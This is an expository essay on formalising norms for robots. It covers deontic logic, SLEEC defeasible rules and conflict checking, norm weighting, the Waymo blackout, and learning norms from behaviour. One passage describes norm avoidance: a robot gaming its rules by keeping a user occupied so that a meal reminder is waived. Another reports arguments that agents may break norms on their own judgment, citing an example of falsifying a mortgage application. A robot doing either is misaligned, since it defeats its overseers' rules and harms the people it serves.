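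Unrestricted factual detachment can produce the wrong duties. Suppose a man is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her, he ought to do it gently. Because he is going to kill her, he would then have a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain. Likewise, a robot about to burst into a room would have a duty to burst in politely, when it should stop instead.

Many logicians therefore allow detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning it is too late to change. This works for the killer and probably for most robots, but someone has to define "too late", because a robot with its front wheels over the threshold could still back out.

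Another option is to attach times to obligations. The robot ought to wait until a nurse comes, and if it goes in before that, it ought to apologise afterwards. This suits apologies, which follow the offence, but it doesn't suit a rule that a robot going in without a nurse should knock first, because the knock comes before the offence. In other cases, the obligations have no order in time. In a standard example, a neighbourhood should have no dogs, and no warning signs if it has no dogs, but if there are dogs there should be signs.

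Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Most believe the ranking approach avoids the paradox, but Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that it still has problems with contrary-to-duty obligations. Thomason and a co-author suspect no single solution exists, because the paradox combines several problems, including how unconditional oughts depend on context and how to formalise conditional ones.

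A delivery robot can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and its designers can check that the logic they choose gives sensible answers for those. They don't need a logic that handles every example in the literature. The paradox is a strong reason to avoid the simplest notation, but it gives little reason to think that norms can't be formalised.

### Norms that last

The directions formula has no place for time. Should the robot answer at once? May it roll away halfway through the explanation? Linear temporal logic, which engineers also use to check software and hardware, can express requirements on a whole sequence of moments:

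G(Asked → (Attends U (Told ∨ Gone)))

G means "at every moment from now on", U means "until" and ∨ means "or". The formula means that whenever someone has asked the robot for directions, the robot must pay attention to that person until it has given them or the person has left. Suppose a visitor asks at second 1 and the robot finishes explaining at second 8. The formula is true if the robot pays attention throughout, but false if it turns to another call at second 4, even if it comes back two seconds later. If the engineer had written only that the robot must "eventually" tell the visitor, an answer the next day would satisfy the formula.

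The formula describes a sequence of events and contains no deontic operator, so the obligation comes from how the robot uses it. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) in which a robot tries to make a set of temporal formulas true. When it cannot satisfy them all, it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations. The penalty is higher for stronger norms and longer violations.

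This design offers a practical way around Chisholm's paradox. An engineer could attach a penalty to breaking each of the three norms about the patient's room. A robot that has gone in already incurs the penalty for not waiting outside, but it can avoid a further penalty by announcing itself and stop the first from growing by leaving. It never concludes that it has two opposite duties, because it only compares penalties. However, adding penalties assumes that the numbers are more than a ranking, and Malle left open whether they are.

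### Olson's theory

Olson's 2025 dissertation combines several of these pieces. Olson writes each norm with two arguments, so Obl(b, c) means that behaviour b is obligatory in context c. Olson accepts factual detachment, partly because of psychological experiments. In one, seeing a picture of a library made people think of being silent if they expected to visit it. In another, people littered more in a place that already had litter. In both cases, the context only had to be a fact about the situation, and nobody had to consider it obligatory.

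The theory also accounts for how a robot gets its norms from people, who give instructions bit by bit and may contradict what they said earlier. Olson therefore uses different symbols for what a person has said and what the person now believes, and provides rules for deriving the second from the first.

The rules rely on some actions being more specific versions of others. Obligations carry over to more general actions. Someone who says you must wear a helmet on a bike also believes you must wear head protection on a bike. Prohibitions carry over to more specific actions, so "Do not cook vegetables" covers cooking peppers. The robot holds each of these conclusions by default, only until the person says something that conflicts with it.

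Suppose someone says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables." Olson's rules imply that the robot should now help cook vegetables but still should not cook peppers by itself. If two statements directly conflict about the same action, the later one takes precedence. Some statements only appear to conflict. "You must cook on Monday" is compatible with "Helping to cook on Monday morning is optional", because one can cook on Monday without helping anyone that morning.

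Olson proves that the rules resolve every type of conflict the theory defines without anyone having to edit the earlier norms. This is an advantage for a robot that receives instructions all day. But the proofs establish only that the rules give the answers Olson considers right. Whether other people would interpret the speaker the same way would have to be tested empirically.

In at least one case they probably would not. Suppose a nurse tells the robot, "Do not go in," and later adds, "If you do go in, go in quietly." Going in quietly is a way of going in, and an obligation to do a specific action carries over to the more general one. Olson's rules then imply that once the robot is inside, the nurse believes it ought to have gone in. This is the gentle killer problem again, in a situation that could easily come up on a ward.

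The rules also apply to one speaker at a time, whereas a norm belongs to a community. Olson has a separate theory for combining what many people say, which accounts for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers. Olson thinks the two theories should fit together but acknowledges not yet knowing how.

### Matching predicates to the world

All these systems start from statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen" or "someone has asked the way", and the robot has to find out whether they are true. Engineers call this grounding. Grounding "in the kitchen" is fairly easy with a map, but "busy" is much harder, since a nurse standing still and looking at a wall chart may be busier than one walking and chatting. Whether a bag is "unattended" depends on where its owner is and whether they mean to come back, so a camera pointed at the bag may not be enough.

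Arnold and Scheutz call norm contexts cluster concepts, meaning that situations of the same kind overlap in various ways without all sharing one defining property, and may have no physical feature in common. People pay for things at a counter, a desk or a self-checkout scanner, and a clerk may also ask them to pay at a table outside the shop. A robot that had learned to expect a counter would fail to recognise some of these as places to pay.

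Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot could start with a detailed description of the first time someone asks it the way, and drop details as it meets new cases. After being asked in a hotel lobby, in a car park and over the phone, it would have removed the furniture, the weather and even the presence of a body from the description. It would be left with only one agent who wants to know the way and another who might be able to tell them.

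This works only if the cases share a feature. If they don't, the robot will keep dropping details until its description is empty and fits every situation. Cases of asking the way share an intention, so the robot must be able to recognise intentions. When cases don't share even an intention, the robot would need a description that allows alternatives, such as "a counter or a desk or a scanner". Arnold and Scheutz recognise that some contexts are like this, but dropping details will not produce such a description. They also suggest that the robot could ask someone to define the context, which may often be the better option.

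Malle and colleagues doubt that people recognise contexts by checking a long list of conditions. A robot might instead estimate the most likely context from whatever features it can detect. Shelves, desks and whispering, or even just two of these, would suggest a library, and the robot would then apply all its library norms.

The robot could also ignore the context and link norms directly to individual features. Somebody giving a speech would trigger "do not interrupt", wherever the speech took place. This relies on features occurring together in the usual way, so the robot would sometimes apply the wrong norm. For example, it might whisper in a furniture showroom because it detects a row of beds.

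In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. That judgement predates today's models that process images and text together, so it is poor evidence of what robots can recognise now. Their practical advice is less dated. A robot that works only in a nursing home or a cafeteria has fewer contexts to tell apart, and its designers can give it a list of reliable signs for each.

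### How specific are norms to a context?

The more norms change between contexts, the more it matters that a robot judges the context correctly. In a preliminary finding, 95% of stated norms applied to only one scene, which suggests that nearly all norms change with context. People also agreed on some norms far more than others. Across various scenes, agreement was 94% for the most common norm and 21% for the eighth most common.

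Some norms are more specific to a setting than others. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of everyday places, including a beach, a boardroom, a restaurant and a cave. Some participants listed what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions), and others listed what one is allowed to do or not allowed to do (prohibitions). Among the ten most common answers of each type for each of the eight scenes, 87.5% of the prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions.

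But people list only the norms that come to mind, and leave out others that apply, such as the rule against murder on a beach. In a second study, the researchers showed participants a scene and a series of actions, and asked about each action. Half of the actions came from the lists for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted 95% of the prescriptions listed for the scene, but also 51% of those listed for other scenes. The second figure may be a little high, because the researchers left out actions that would be absurd in another place, such as borrowing books in a public toilet. Even so, many norms clearly apply in more places than the lists suggest.

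The same study suggests that nearly everyone may accept a norm when asked about it, even if only 21% think to mention it. An engineer who used such figures to estimate how many people accept a norm would greatly underestimate support for many ordinary norms.

Response times suggest how a robot might store its norms. Participants recognised a prescription faster when it belonged to the scene in front of them (1,087 milliseconds) than when it didn't (1,330). They recognised prohibitions slightly more slowly when they belonged to the scene. The researchers think that seeing a place brings its prescriptions to mind, whereas people recall a prohibition only when they consider doing what it forbids. That fits the 2019 design by Malle and colleagues, in which a robot works mainly from its prescriptions. Such a robot could check its prohibitions only when considering an action, but it would still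 need to know its location to apply a rule such as "no phone calls in the library".

These studies made the task easier than it would be for a robot. The eight scenes were very different, and the researchers acknowledge that eight kinds of restaurant would probably have shared more norms. They also told participants in the listing study what role to imagine before each picture, such as a farm worker harvesting vegetables. A robot in a restaurant would have to work out for itself who is a waiter, who is a customer, and which of these roles people think it has.

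## Exceptions, conflicts and the growing number of rules

A robot that has recognised its context correctly still needs to know when a norm has an exception. A waiter should not interrupt diners unless one of them is choking. Logicians call a rule defeasible if further information can cancel its conclusion, and call the cancelling condition a defeater. Someone has to think of each defeater, write it down and make sure it doesn't conflict with the other rules.

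### Building a rule with "unless"

In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced a format for defeasible rules called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Each rule has a default response and any number of defeaters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, while other software handles its overall objectives.

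Townsend's example is a robot in a nursing home. Its rule starts simply:

When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.

This could expose someone who is getting dressed, so a person concerned about privacy would add a defeater:

… unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

A carer might then object that closed curtains could make some users panic. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, mention a claustrophobic patient who insists on keeping the curtains open while the robot dresses them. The rule therefore gets an exception to its exception:

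… unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate this rule into ordinary logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Three more letters stand for obligations: *o* to open the curtains, *n* not to open them, and *s* to explain why.

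| Situation | Formula | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks and is dressed | a ∧ d → o | Open the curtains |
| The user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed | a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s | Leave them closed and explain |
| The user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed | a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o | Open the curtains |

Standard logic software can combine these formulas with what the robot senses and work out what the robot must do. But the software treats *o* and *n* as unrelated symbols. An engineer has to specify that the robot cannot both open the curtains and leave them closed, or the software will not detect the conflict in a rule set that demands both.

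The word "unless" also needs care. Troquard and colleagues conclude that it specifies only what happens when the exception does not hold. The words "in which case" have to introduce what happens when it does. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to mean that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then join remotely.

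When writing an exception to a rule, it is easy to leave out a prohibition that should go with it. One rule in Feng and colleagues' paper requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. In their translation, the exception removes the duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid opening them. A robot that opened the curtains and exposed an underdressed user would comply with the rule as written but plainly defeat its purpose.

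The order of the exceptions can matter too. Suppose a doctor adds "unless the user has a migraine, in which case the robot asks first" as the last defeater in the nursing-home rule. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, a defeater takes effect only if all the earlier ones hold, so a dressed user with a migraine would get bright light at once. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a SLEEC language in which any true defeater replaces the default, so the robot would ask first. The doctor presumably wants the robot to ask first, but would have to know how the software handles a list of exceptions to be sure that it will.

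### Checking rules against each other

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the checking with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

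Both rules look reasonable. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by minute 3 but must not call before minute 4, so it will break a rule whatever it does.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the user's refusal then counts for only a minute, even when there is no smoke. Another option is to let a smoke alarm override the refusal and otherwise keep the ban at four minutes. Software can detect the contradiction, but choosing between these repairs requires deciding how much the user's wishes should count.

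Another check found a more dangerous fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would stop the robot from calling for help when it was most needed. The repair limits the ban to responsive users. Even a small change like this can require a new capability, because the robot must now be able to tell whether a user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a response.

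*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of problem:

- Vacuous conflict: triggering a rule always leads to a violation.
- Situational conflict: triggering it leads to a violation in some situations, as with the smoke alarm.
- Redundancy: removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- Over-restrictiveness: the rules block something that the robot has to be able to do.
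- Insufficiency: a robot can follow every rule and still do something that people want to prevent.

Situational conflicts are probably the hardest for people to spot, because each rule works most of the time. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient withdraws consent to be tracked while a system is monitoring them outdoors. Stopping the tracking would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs, so the controller gets stuck.

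Engineers also have to resolve conflicts before they delete redundant rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if an event always leads to a conflict, any other rule with the same trigger will look redundant. A contradiction implies everything, including whatever the other rule requires. An engineer who deletes that rule before resolving the conflict might remove one that the robot needs.

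To check for over-restrictiveness and insufficiency, the software needs a list of things the robot must be able to do and a list of outcomes it must avoid, both written by people. The check on ALMI could reveal the problem with unconscious users because helping them was part of the robot's stated purpose. If nobody has thought of a danger, the software will not report that the rules fail to prevent it.

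Feng and colleagues tried their checks in nine case studies, ranging from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote a total of 233 rules, an average of about 26 per case study. The teams using the tool, which included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers, worked through 62 problems, or roughly one for every four rules.

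The number of problems suggests that specialists who write sensible rules one at a time often produce a set that doesn't fit together. People wrote only a small number of rules for each system, but the system may need far more, so the small number doesn't show that all the necessary norms can be coded by hand.

### How fast the work grows

Suppose a robot has 40 norms. Checking every pair for conflicts takes 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 comparisons, and a 41st norm adds another 40. Checking pairs isn't always enough. A robot with ten minutes to make three five-minute deliveries can make any two on time, but not all three. Checking every group of three among the 40 norms would take another 9,880 comparisons.

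The number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no circumstance a robot has to consider, such as whether the user is dressed or whether an alarm is sounding. Twenty such circumstances can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A person who took ten seconds to judge each combination would need almost 3,000 hours.

A rule with 20 defeaters in Troquard and colleagues' format compiles into 21 lines, rather than one for each of a million situations, because each line covers every situation in which the same exceptions apply. The lines get longer as exceptions accumulate, so the formula's size grows with the square of the rule's size, but 20 one-word defeaters still produce only 251 conditions.

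The checking software uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, to look for a single situation in which the rules clash, so it doesn't have to list every situation either. Once the solver assumes that nobody has asked about the curtains, it can ignore the curtain rule in all 524,288 situations where nobody has. LEGOS-SLEEC applies this kind of reasoning to the whole rule set, so it could in principle find the clash between the three deliveries, which a tool that compares only pairs of rules would miss.

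Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of SLEEC rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete. No known method is fast for every rule set, and the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. This is probably a minor concern for one robot with a few dozen rules.

Most of the cost is human labour. In the process Calinescu and colleagues propose, a team first lists what the robot can sense and do. It then draws up rules with ethicists, lawyers, users and others, and revises them whenever a check finds a fault. Non-technical participants often ask for things the robot cannot do, while engineers overlook nuances in these requests. If the participants cannot agree, or the robot would need an ability that is too expensive, the team may have to cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues regard that as a good outcome, since it prevents a robot that would violate people's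 norms.

Software can also check the team's design. In one candidate design for ALMI, the robot finished its current task before dealing with an emergency. An automated check produced a timeline in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call for help came after five minutes instead of four.

Nobody has a good way to tell when the list of exceptions is long enough. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, writes that engineers often have to write norms by hand and may find it even harder to identify the reasons that suspend a norm or reinstate it. He proposes an algorithm to extract these reasons automatically.

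Alcaraz also investigates norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games its norms much as it might exploit a badly designed reward. Exceptions make this possible. ALMI has to tell its user when it is time to eat, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. If a robot learned that announcing meals slowed down its other work, it could keep the user occupied. So each exception needs a further check on whether the robot can trigger it.

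### Giving norms weights

Some conflicts will remain after all this checking, and the robot must still act. One option is Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm, which picks the plan with the lowest total penalty.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give an exact measure of how long a violation lasts. They divide the robot's behaviour into time steps and find the smallest number they would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the norm. Later steps count for less. The penalty is this discounted count multiplied by the norm's weight.

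Suppose a hospital robot is escorting a frail patient, who sits down to rest beside a narrow doorway. The robot blocks the doorway by standing next to the chair, and a porter arrives with a bed. The norm against blocking doorways has a weight of 5, and the norm of staying with the patient has a weight of 2. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the penalties are:

| Plan | Steps blocking the doorway | Steps away from the patient | Total penalty |
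|---|---|---|---|
| Stay until the patient has rested | 3 | 0 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Move away until the bed has passed | 0 | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The robot moves away. If the weight for staying with the patient were 4 instead of 2, moving away would have a penalty of 16 and the robot would stay. The decision changes at a weight of 3.75, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the right weight is above or below that.

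Designers could choose the weights or take them from surveys such as Malle's, though those ratings may show only the order of the terms. With the ratings as weights, the penalty for breaking a "suggested" norm for two steps would be 10.72, slightly more than the 10.30 for breaking a "required" norm for one step. Few people would want a robot to block a fire exit for one step to avoid breaking a suggested norm for two.

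Giving later steps less weight gives the robot a reason to put violations off. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a violation ten steps from now counts only about 35% as much as the same violation now. Norms with a brief trigger pose another problem. In the temporal formula for giving directions, the duty begins at the moment someone asks, so deleting that one step removes the request and the formula then holds. Ignoring a visitor for ten minutes therefore carries no larger penalty than ignoring them for a second. An engineer could avoid this by writing the norm so that it applies at every step while someone is waiting for an answer.

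### When nobody wrote an exception

Weights only help if the robot has every norm that matters. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) ask when an artificial agent may break a norm without relying on an exception in the rules. Their reasons for breaking one include protecting the interests or values of the person the agent serves, serving the public, and protesting against the norm itself. For example, a self-driving car might cross a solid line to avoid an accident, or block a merging car that would hold up an ambulance.

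Singh and Singh adapt three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that a reason of this kind must pass. If a car drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, the objective test is whether there is evidence that a collision was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car believed that it was. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre made sense in the circumstances. Risking several head-on collisions to avoid a minor bump would fail this test.

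They look for answers in court cases, where people have argued at length about real violations. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock during a storm, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the US Supreme Court protected a therapist's notes from disclosure. But in *Tarasoff*, California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a therapist after a patient confided that he intended to kill a woman and nobody warned her or her parents. Both cases involved a professional's duty to keep a client's secrets, but only *Tarasoff* involved imminent danger to someone.

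Singh and Singh turn this into a pattern of argument that software could use. If an agent ought to protect its client's interest, and breaking a certain norm would protect that interest, then the agent should break the norm. The conclusion is provisional and stands only if the deviation passes the three tests.

In one of Singh and Singh's examples, a volunteer overstates a poor client's income on a mortgage application. If the aim is to get the client an expensive house, the deviation may fail the objective test, because the client could be left with payments they cannot afford. If the aim is to offset a bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the deviation may pass all three tests. That judgment is open to dispute, since the application is false either way.

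The tests identify what someone needs to find out before excusing a violation, but they don't make it easier to find out. A court can spend weeks hearing both sides after the event, while a robot may have seconds to decide. Singh and Singh suggest training a system to answer the questions in a particular field, or asking a person in difficult cases. A robot that asks a person also needs a way to choose what to do while it waits for the answer.

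### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, found this out on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights is a traffic rule as well as a social norm, but it has the same structure as the curtain rule. The cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for a "confirmation check" before it crosses. The full rule is roughly that a car treats the junction as a four-way stop unless it needs confirmation, in which case it asks a remote assistant and waits.

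This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some lights were out by noon but its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above normal and replies took longer. Some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

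Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the regulator's definition of one that cannot proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of them, so the total overstates the problem at dark traffic lights.

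The remaining cars still caused serious trouble. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing. Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

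Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and nothing in the company's account or the city's suggests that the rule to treat them as four-way stops was a mistake.

The rule for when to request confirmation was part of the problem. Each car applied it separately, without accounting for the power being out across the district. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In the large blackout, hundreds of cars sent far more requests than the assistants could answer promptly.

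But the main failure was in the fallback procedure. A car that asked for help waited where it was until someone replied, even at a junction. Before the outage, Smith had argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a fully automated car awaiting help should keep moving safely or reach a safe state, instead of pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also suspected that the industry has poor systems for handling more requests than its assistants can manage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, similarly told Fortune (2025) that Waymo had failed in operational management, not in its cars' software.

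The SLEEC language has a keyword, "otherwise", for what to do when a required response does not come in time. A rule could have required a reply within, say, a minute, and otherwise required the car to pull over. Such a rule is harder to follow in a traffic jam than to write, especially as some of the robotaxis were blocking one another.

Checking the rules for conflicts probably would not have revealed the problem, because each car's own rules were consistent. It arose when hundreds of cars relied on the same small group of people. A check for insufficiency might have found it, but only if someone had listed "stuck at a junction" as an outcome to avoid and had allowed for late replies.

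Regulators and experts disagreed with Waymo about how much needed to change. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo told the Utilities Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rule-making needed to address.

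Waymo made changes in 2026. Its January filing described an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told city leaders in March that cars in a regional outage no longer needed to contact remote assistance at dark lights. In effect, Waymo made a regional outage a defeater for the condition for asking. The company also promised more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems, but declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

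Staff at the state's Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions in general, and Waymo supplied it, according to an August letter from Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission.

Waymo cars again held up traffic when San Francisco flooded in November 2026. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, with more storms expected, the company suspended all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no date for its return. A rule that takes every car off the road in bad weather needs few exceptions, but it leaves passengers without the service.

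## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Written rules leave many gaps, and a robot might fill some of them by watching people. A car that observed enough drivers at dark traffic lights might learn how they take turns without an engineer writing anything down. But it would still have to work out which of the things people do are norms. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the same data, and more data of the same kind may fit them all equally well.

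Arnold and Scheutz raise the first three ambiguities below, and Malle and colleagues the fourth.

| What the robot observes | A norm could explain it | So could something else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does A | A is obligatory | People like doing A, or do it from habit |
| Nobody does A | A is forbidden | A is allowed but unattractive |
| Someone does A and nobody objects | A is allowed | A is forbidden, but nobody noticed or bothered to object |
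| One person does A and the others do not | That person is breaking a norm | That person has a different role |

In the classroom described in the last row, a robot that watched thirty pupils sit down and raise their hands before speaking would wrongly infer that the teacher, who does neither, is breaking the rules.

These mistakes have different consequences. Arnold and Scheutz point out that failing to take the best action only means missing some reward, while failing to meet an obligation may mean breaking the law. A robot that mistook an obligation for a preference might ignore it whenever it became inconvenient.

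### A hundred people in a queue

Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue at the ice-cream stand. Both behaviours are common, but only the queueing follows a norm.

Suppose a robot considers two explanations for the queue. Either there is a norm, or people simply prefer to wait in order. It starts by treating the two as equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. Bayes' rule tells it how to update them:

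new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if there is a norm ÷ its probability if there is only a preference)

If each customer has a 95% chance of joining the queue under either explanation, each one the robot sees join multiplies the odds between the explanations by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. Odds that start at 1:1 are still 1:1 after a hundred customers.

Then a man walks straight to the front and somebody scolds him. Suppose this has an 80% chance of happening if queueing is a norm, but only a 5% chance if it is a preference, since a few people scold strangers even when no norm has been broken. The odds go from even to 80 ÷ 5 = 16 to 1, and the probability of a norm rises to 16/17, or about 94%, so the robot learns more about whether queueing is a norm from this one scolding than from watching a hundred people queue.

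The result depends on the two explanations predicting exactly the same behaviour. If 99% of people would queue under a norm and only 90% under a preference, each customer who queued would multiply the odds in favour of a norm by 1.1, and a hundred independent customers would raise them from even to almost 14,000 to 1. But the robot would need to know those percentages, and a slightly stronger preference would also predict 99%. Customers also copy the people in front of them, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent customers would.

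### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues divide the evidence for norms into instruction, behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm. It can even indicate how common a behaviour is, as in "Everybody here is making a donation". But people seldom state their norms, and when they do, they leave out part of the context and the action. A robot cannot learn from a "Please queue here" sign whether a father who took his child to the toilet may return to his place.

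Behaviour is easy to observe. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether people clear away their own dishes. Uniformity is a further clue that a norm exists, because people wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways. It is not proof, since nearly everyone opens an umbrella when it rains without a norm requiring it. Behaviour reveals even less about prohibitions, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply with them.

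The consequences of an action can help to separate norms from desires. Everyone would rather order as soon as they arrive, so waiting suggests that people are following a norm. An action that benefits someone else, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. A rare action that plainly harms someone, such as taking their ice cream, suggests that the person who did it broke a prohibition. To use this evidence, a robot has to work out what people wanted and what they gave up. But people also put up with discomfort that nobody demands of them, such as when they jog in the rain. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing algorithm could use evidence from consequences in this way.

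Disapproval is the clearest sign of a prohibition, and its intensity shows how strong the norm is. Praise is less useful, because people are rarely praised for ordinary compliance such as standing in line. But disapproval requires a violation, and violations are rarest in communities that follow their norms well, where designers would most like a robot to learn. In 2026, Alcaraz still lists how to detect prohibitions without enforcement as a research question.

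A robot could use one kind of evidence to fill gaps in another. For example, scolding reveals prohibitions that ordinary behaviour doesn't show. But Malle and colleagues doubt that observation alone will ever be enough, because it provides too few examples to learn norms that vary so much with context.

### Is matching people's behaviour enough?

Arnold and Scheutz consider a defence of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do. The defence is that if a robot behaves as the norms require, it may not matter whether it can tell an obligation from a preference. This is quite convincing at the ice-cream stand, where the robot loses little by queueing, whether people queue out of obligation or preference.

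The same reasoning applies to rewards, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses how to choose well when several rewards fit the data. This works as long as those rewards lead to similar actions.

Arnold and Scheutz argue that a reward learned from observed behaviour often won't lead a robot to act well in a new situation. For example, if a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a truck, a robot could push them to safety. But if it has seen people push each other only in other contexts, its learned reward gives it no reason to push. The reward would have to include keeping the pedestrian unharmed, and they think learned rewards typically won't.

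However, a robot with the explicit norm "do not push people" would not push either, unless it also had a norm about preventing worse harm and a rule for which norm takes priority. A learner whose reward did cover injuries might act correctly. The example mainly shows that the robot must represent harm, which it could do with or without explicit norms.

The argument from explanation is stronger. A robot without explicit norms cannot cite them to justify its actions, and may also struggle with a correction that relies on a reason. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a manager who tells a cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe," after an unprecedented spill. The robot has no time to experiment, so it needs a concept of safety that it can immediately connect to its cleaning task.

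Kasenberg and colleagues tested a different weakness: standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that depends only on the current moment. In their simulation, a robot should care for a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. The patient signalled only occasionally, and the robot's description of the current moment did not include earlier signals. In each of 500 trials, the robot trained this way either gave care without consent or withheld wanted care in 30% to 70% of the time steps.

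Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding "the patient currently consents" to the description would solve the problem, but they argue that a designer who knows which facts to add practically knows the norm already. They also accept that a neural network with memory could in principle store the missing information. The failure is therefore a limit of the standard method, and more capable learners may avoid it.

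### Looking for rules in behaviour

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, which searches for an explicit formula that explains the behaviour. Their algorithm looks for short temporal logic formulas that the observed agent violates much less than a randomly moving agent would. The consent rule can be written in temporal logic, but they did not show the algorithm finding it, and they expected the search to take a long time.

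Kasenberg and colleagues also tried the algorithm on agents that had no norms and moved around a grid of 16 cells in pursuit of randomly assigned rewards. The algorithm found formulas anyway, and a robot that followed them often earned almost as much reward as the original agent. They count this as a success because the formulas predict behaviour well, but it also means that a robot using the algorithm could mistake preferences for norms. The algorithm compares behaviour with random movement, and any agent pursuing a goal will move differently.

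*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* resolves the ambiguity with a strong assumption. If demonstrators always take the same action in a given situation, the learner treats it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

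The learner observed 1,000 simulated trips to the baskets in a supermarket and found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions it had to consider. It could then complete the task almost every time from the start of training, without violating any norms. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours on the same small task and recovered a reward for reaching the baskets, but no norms.

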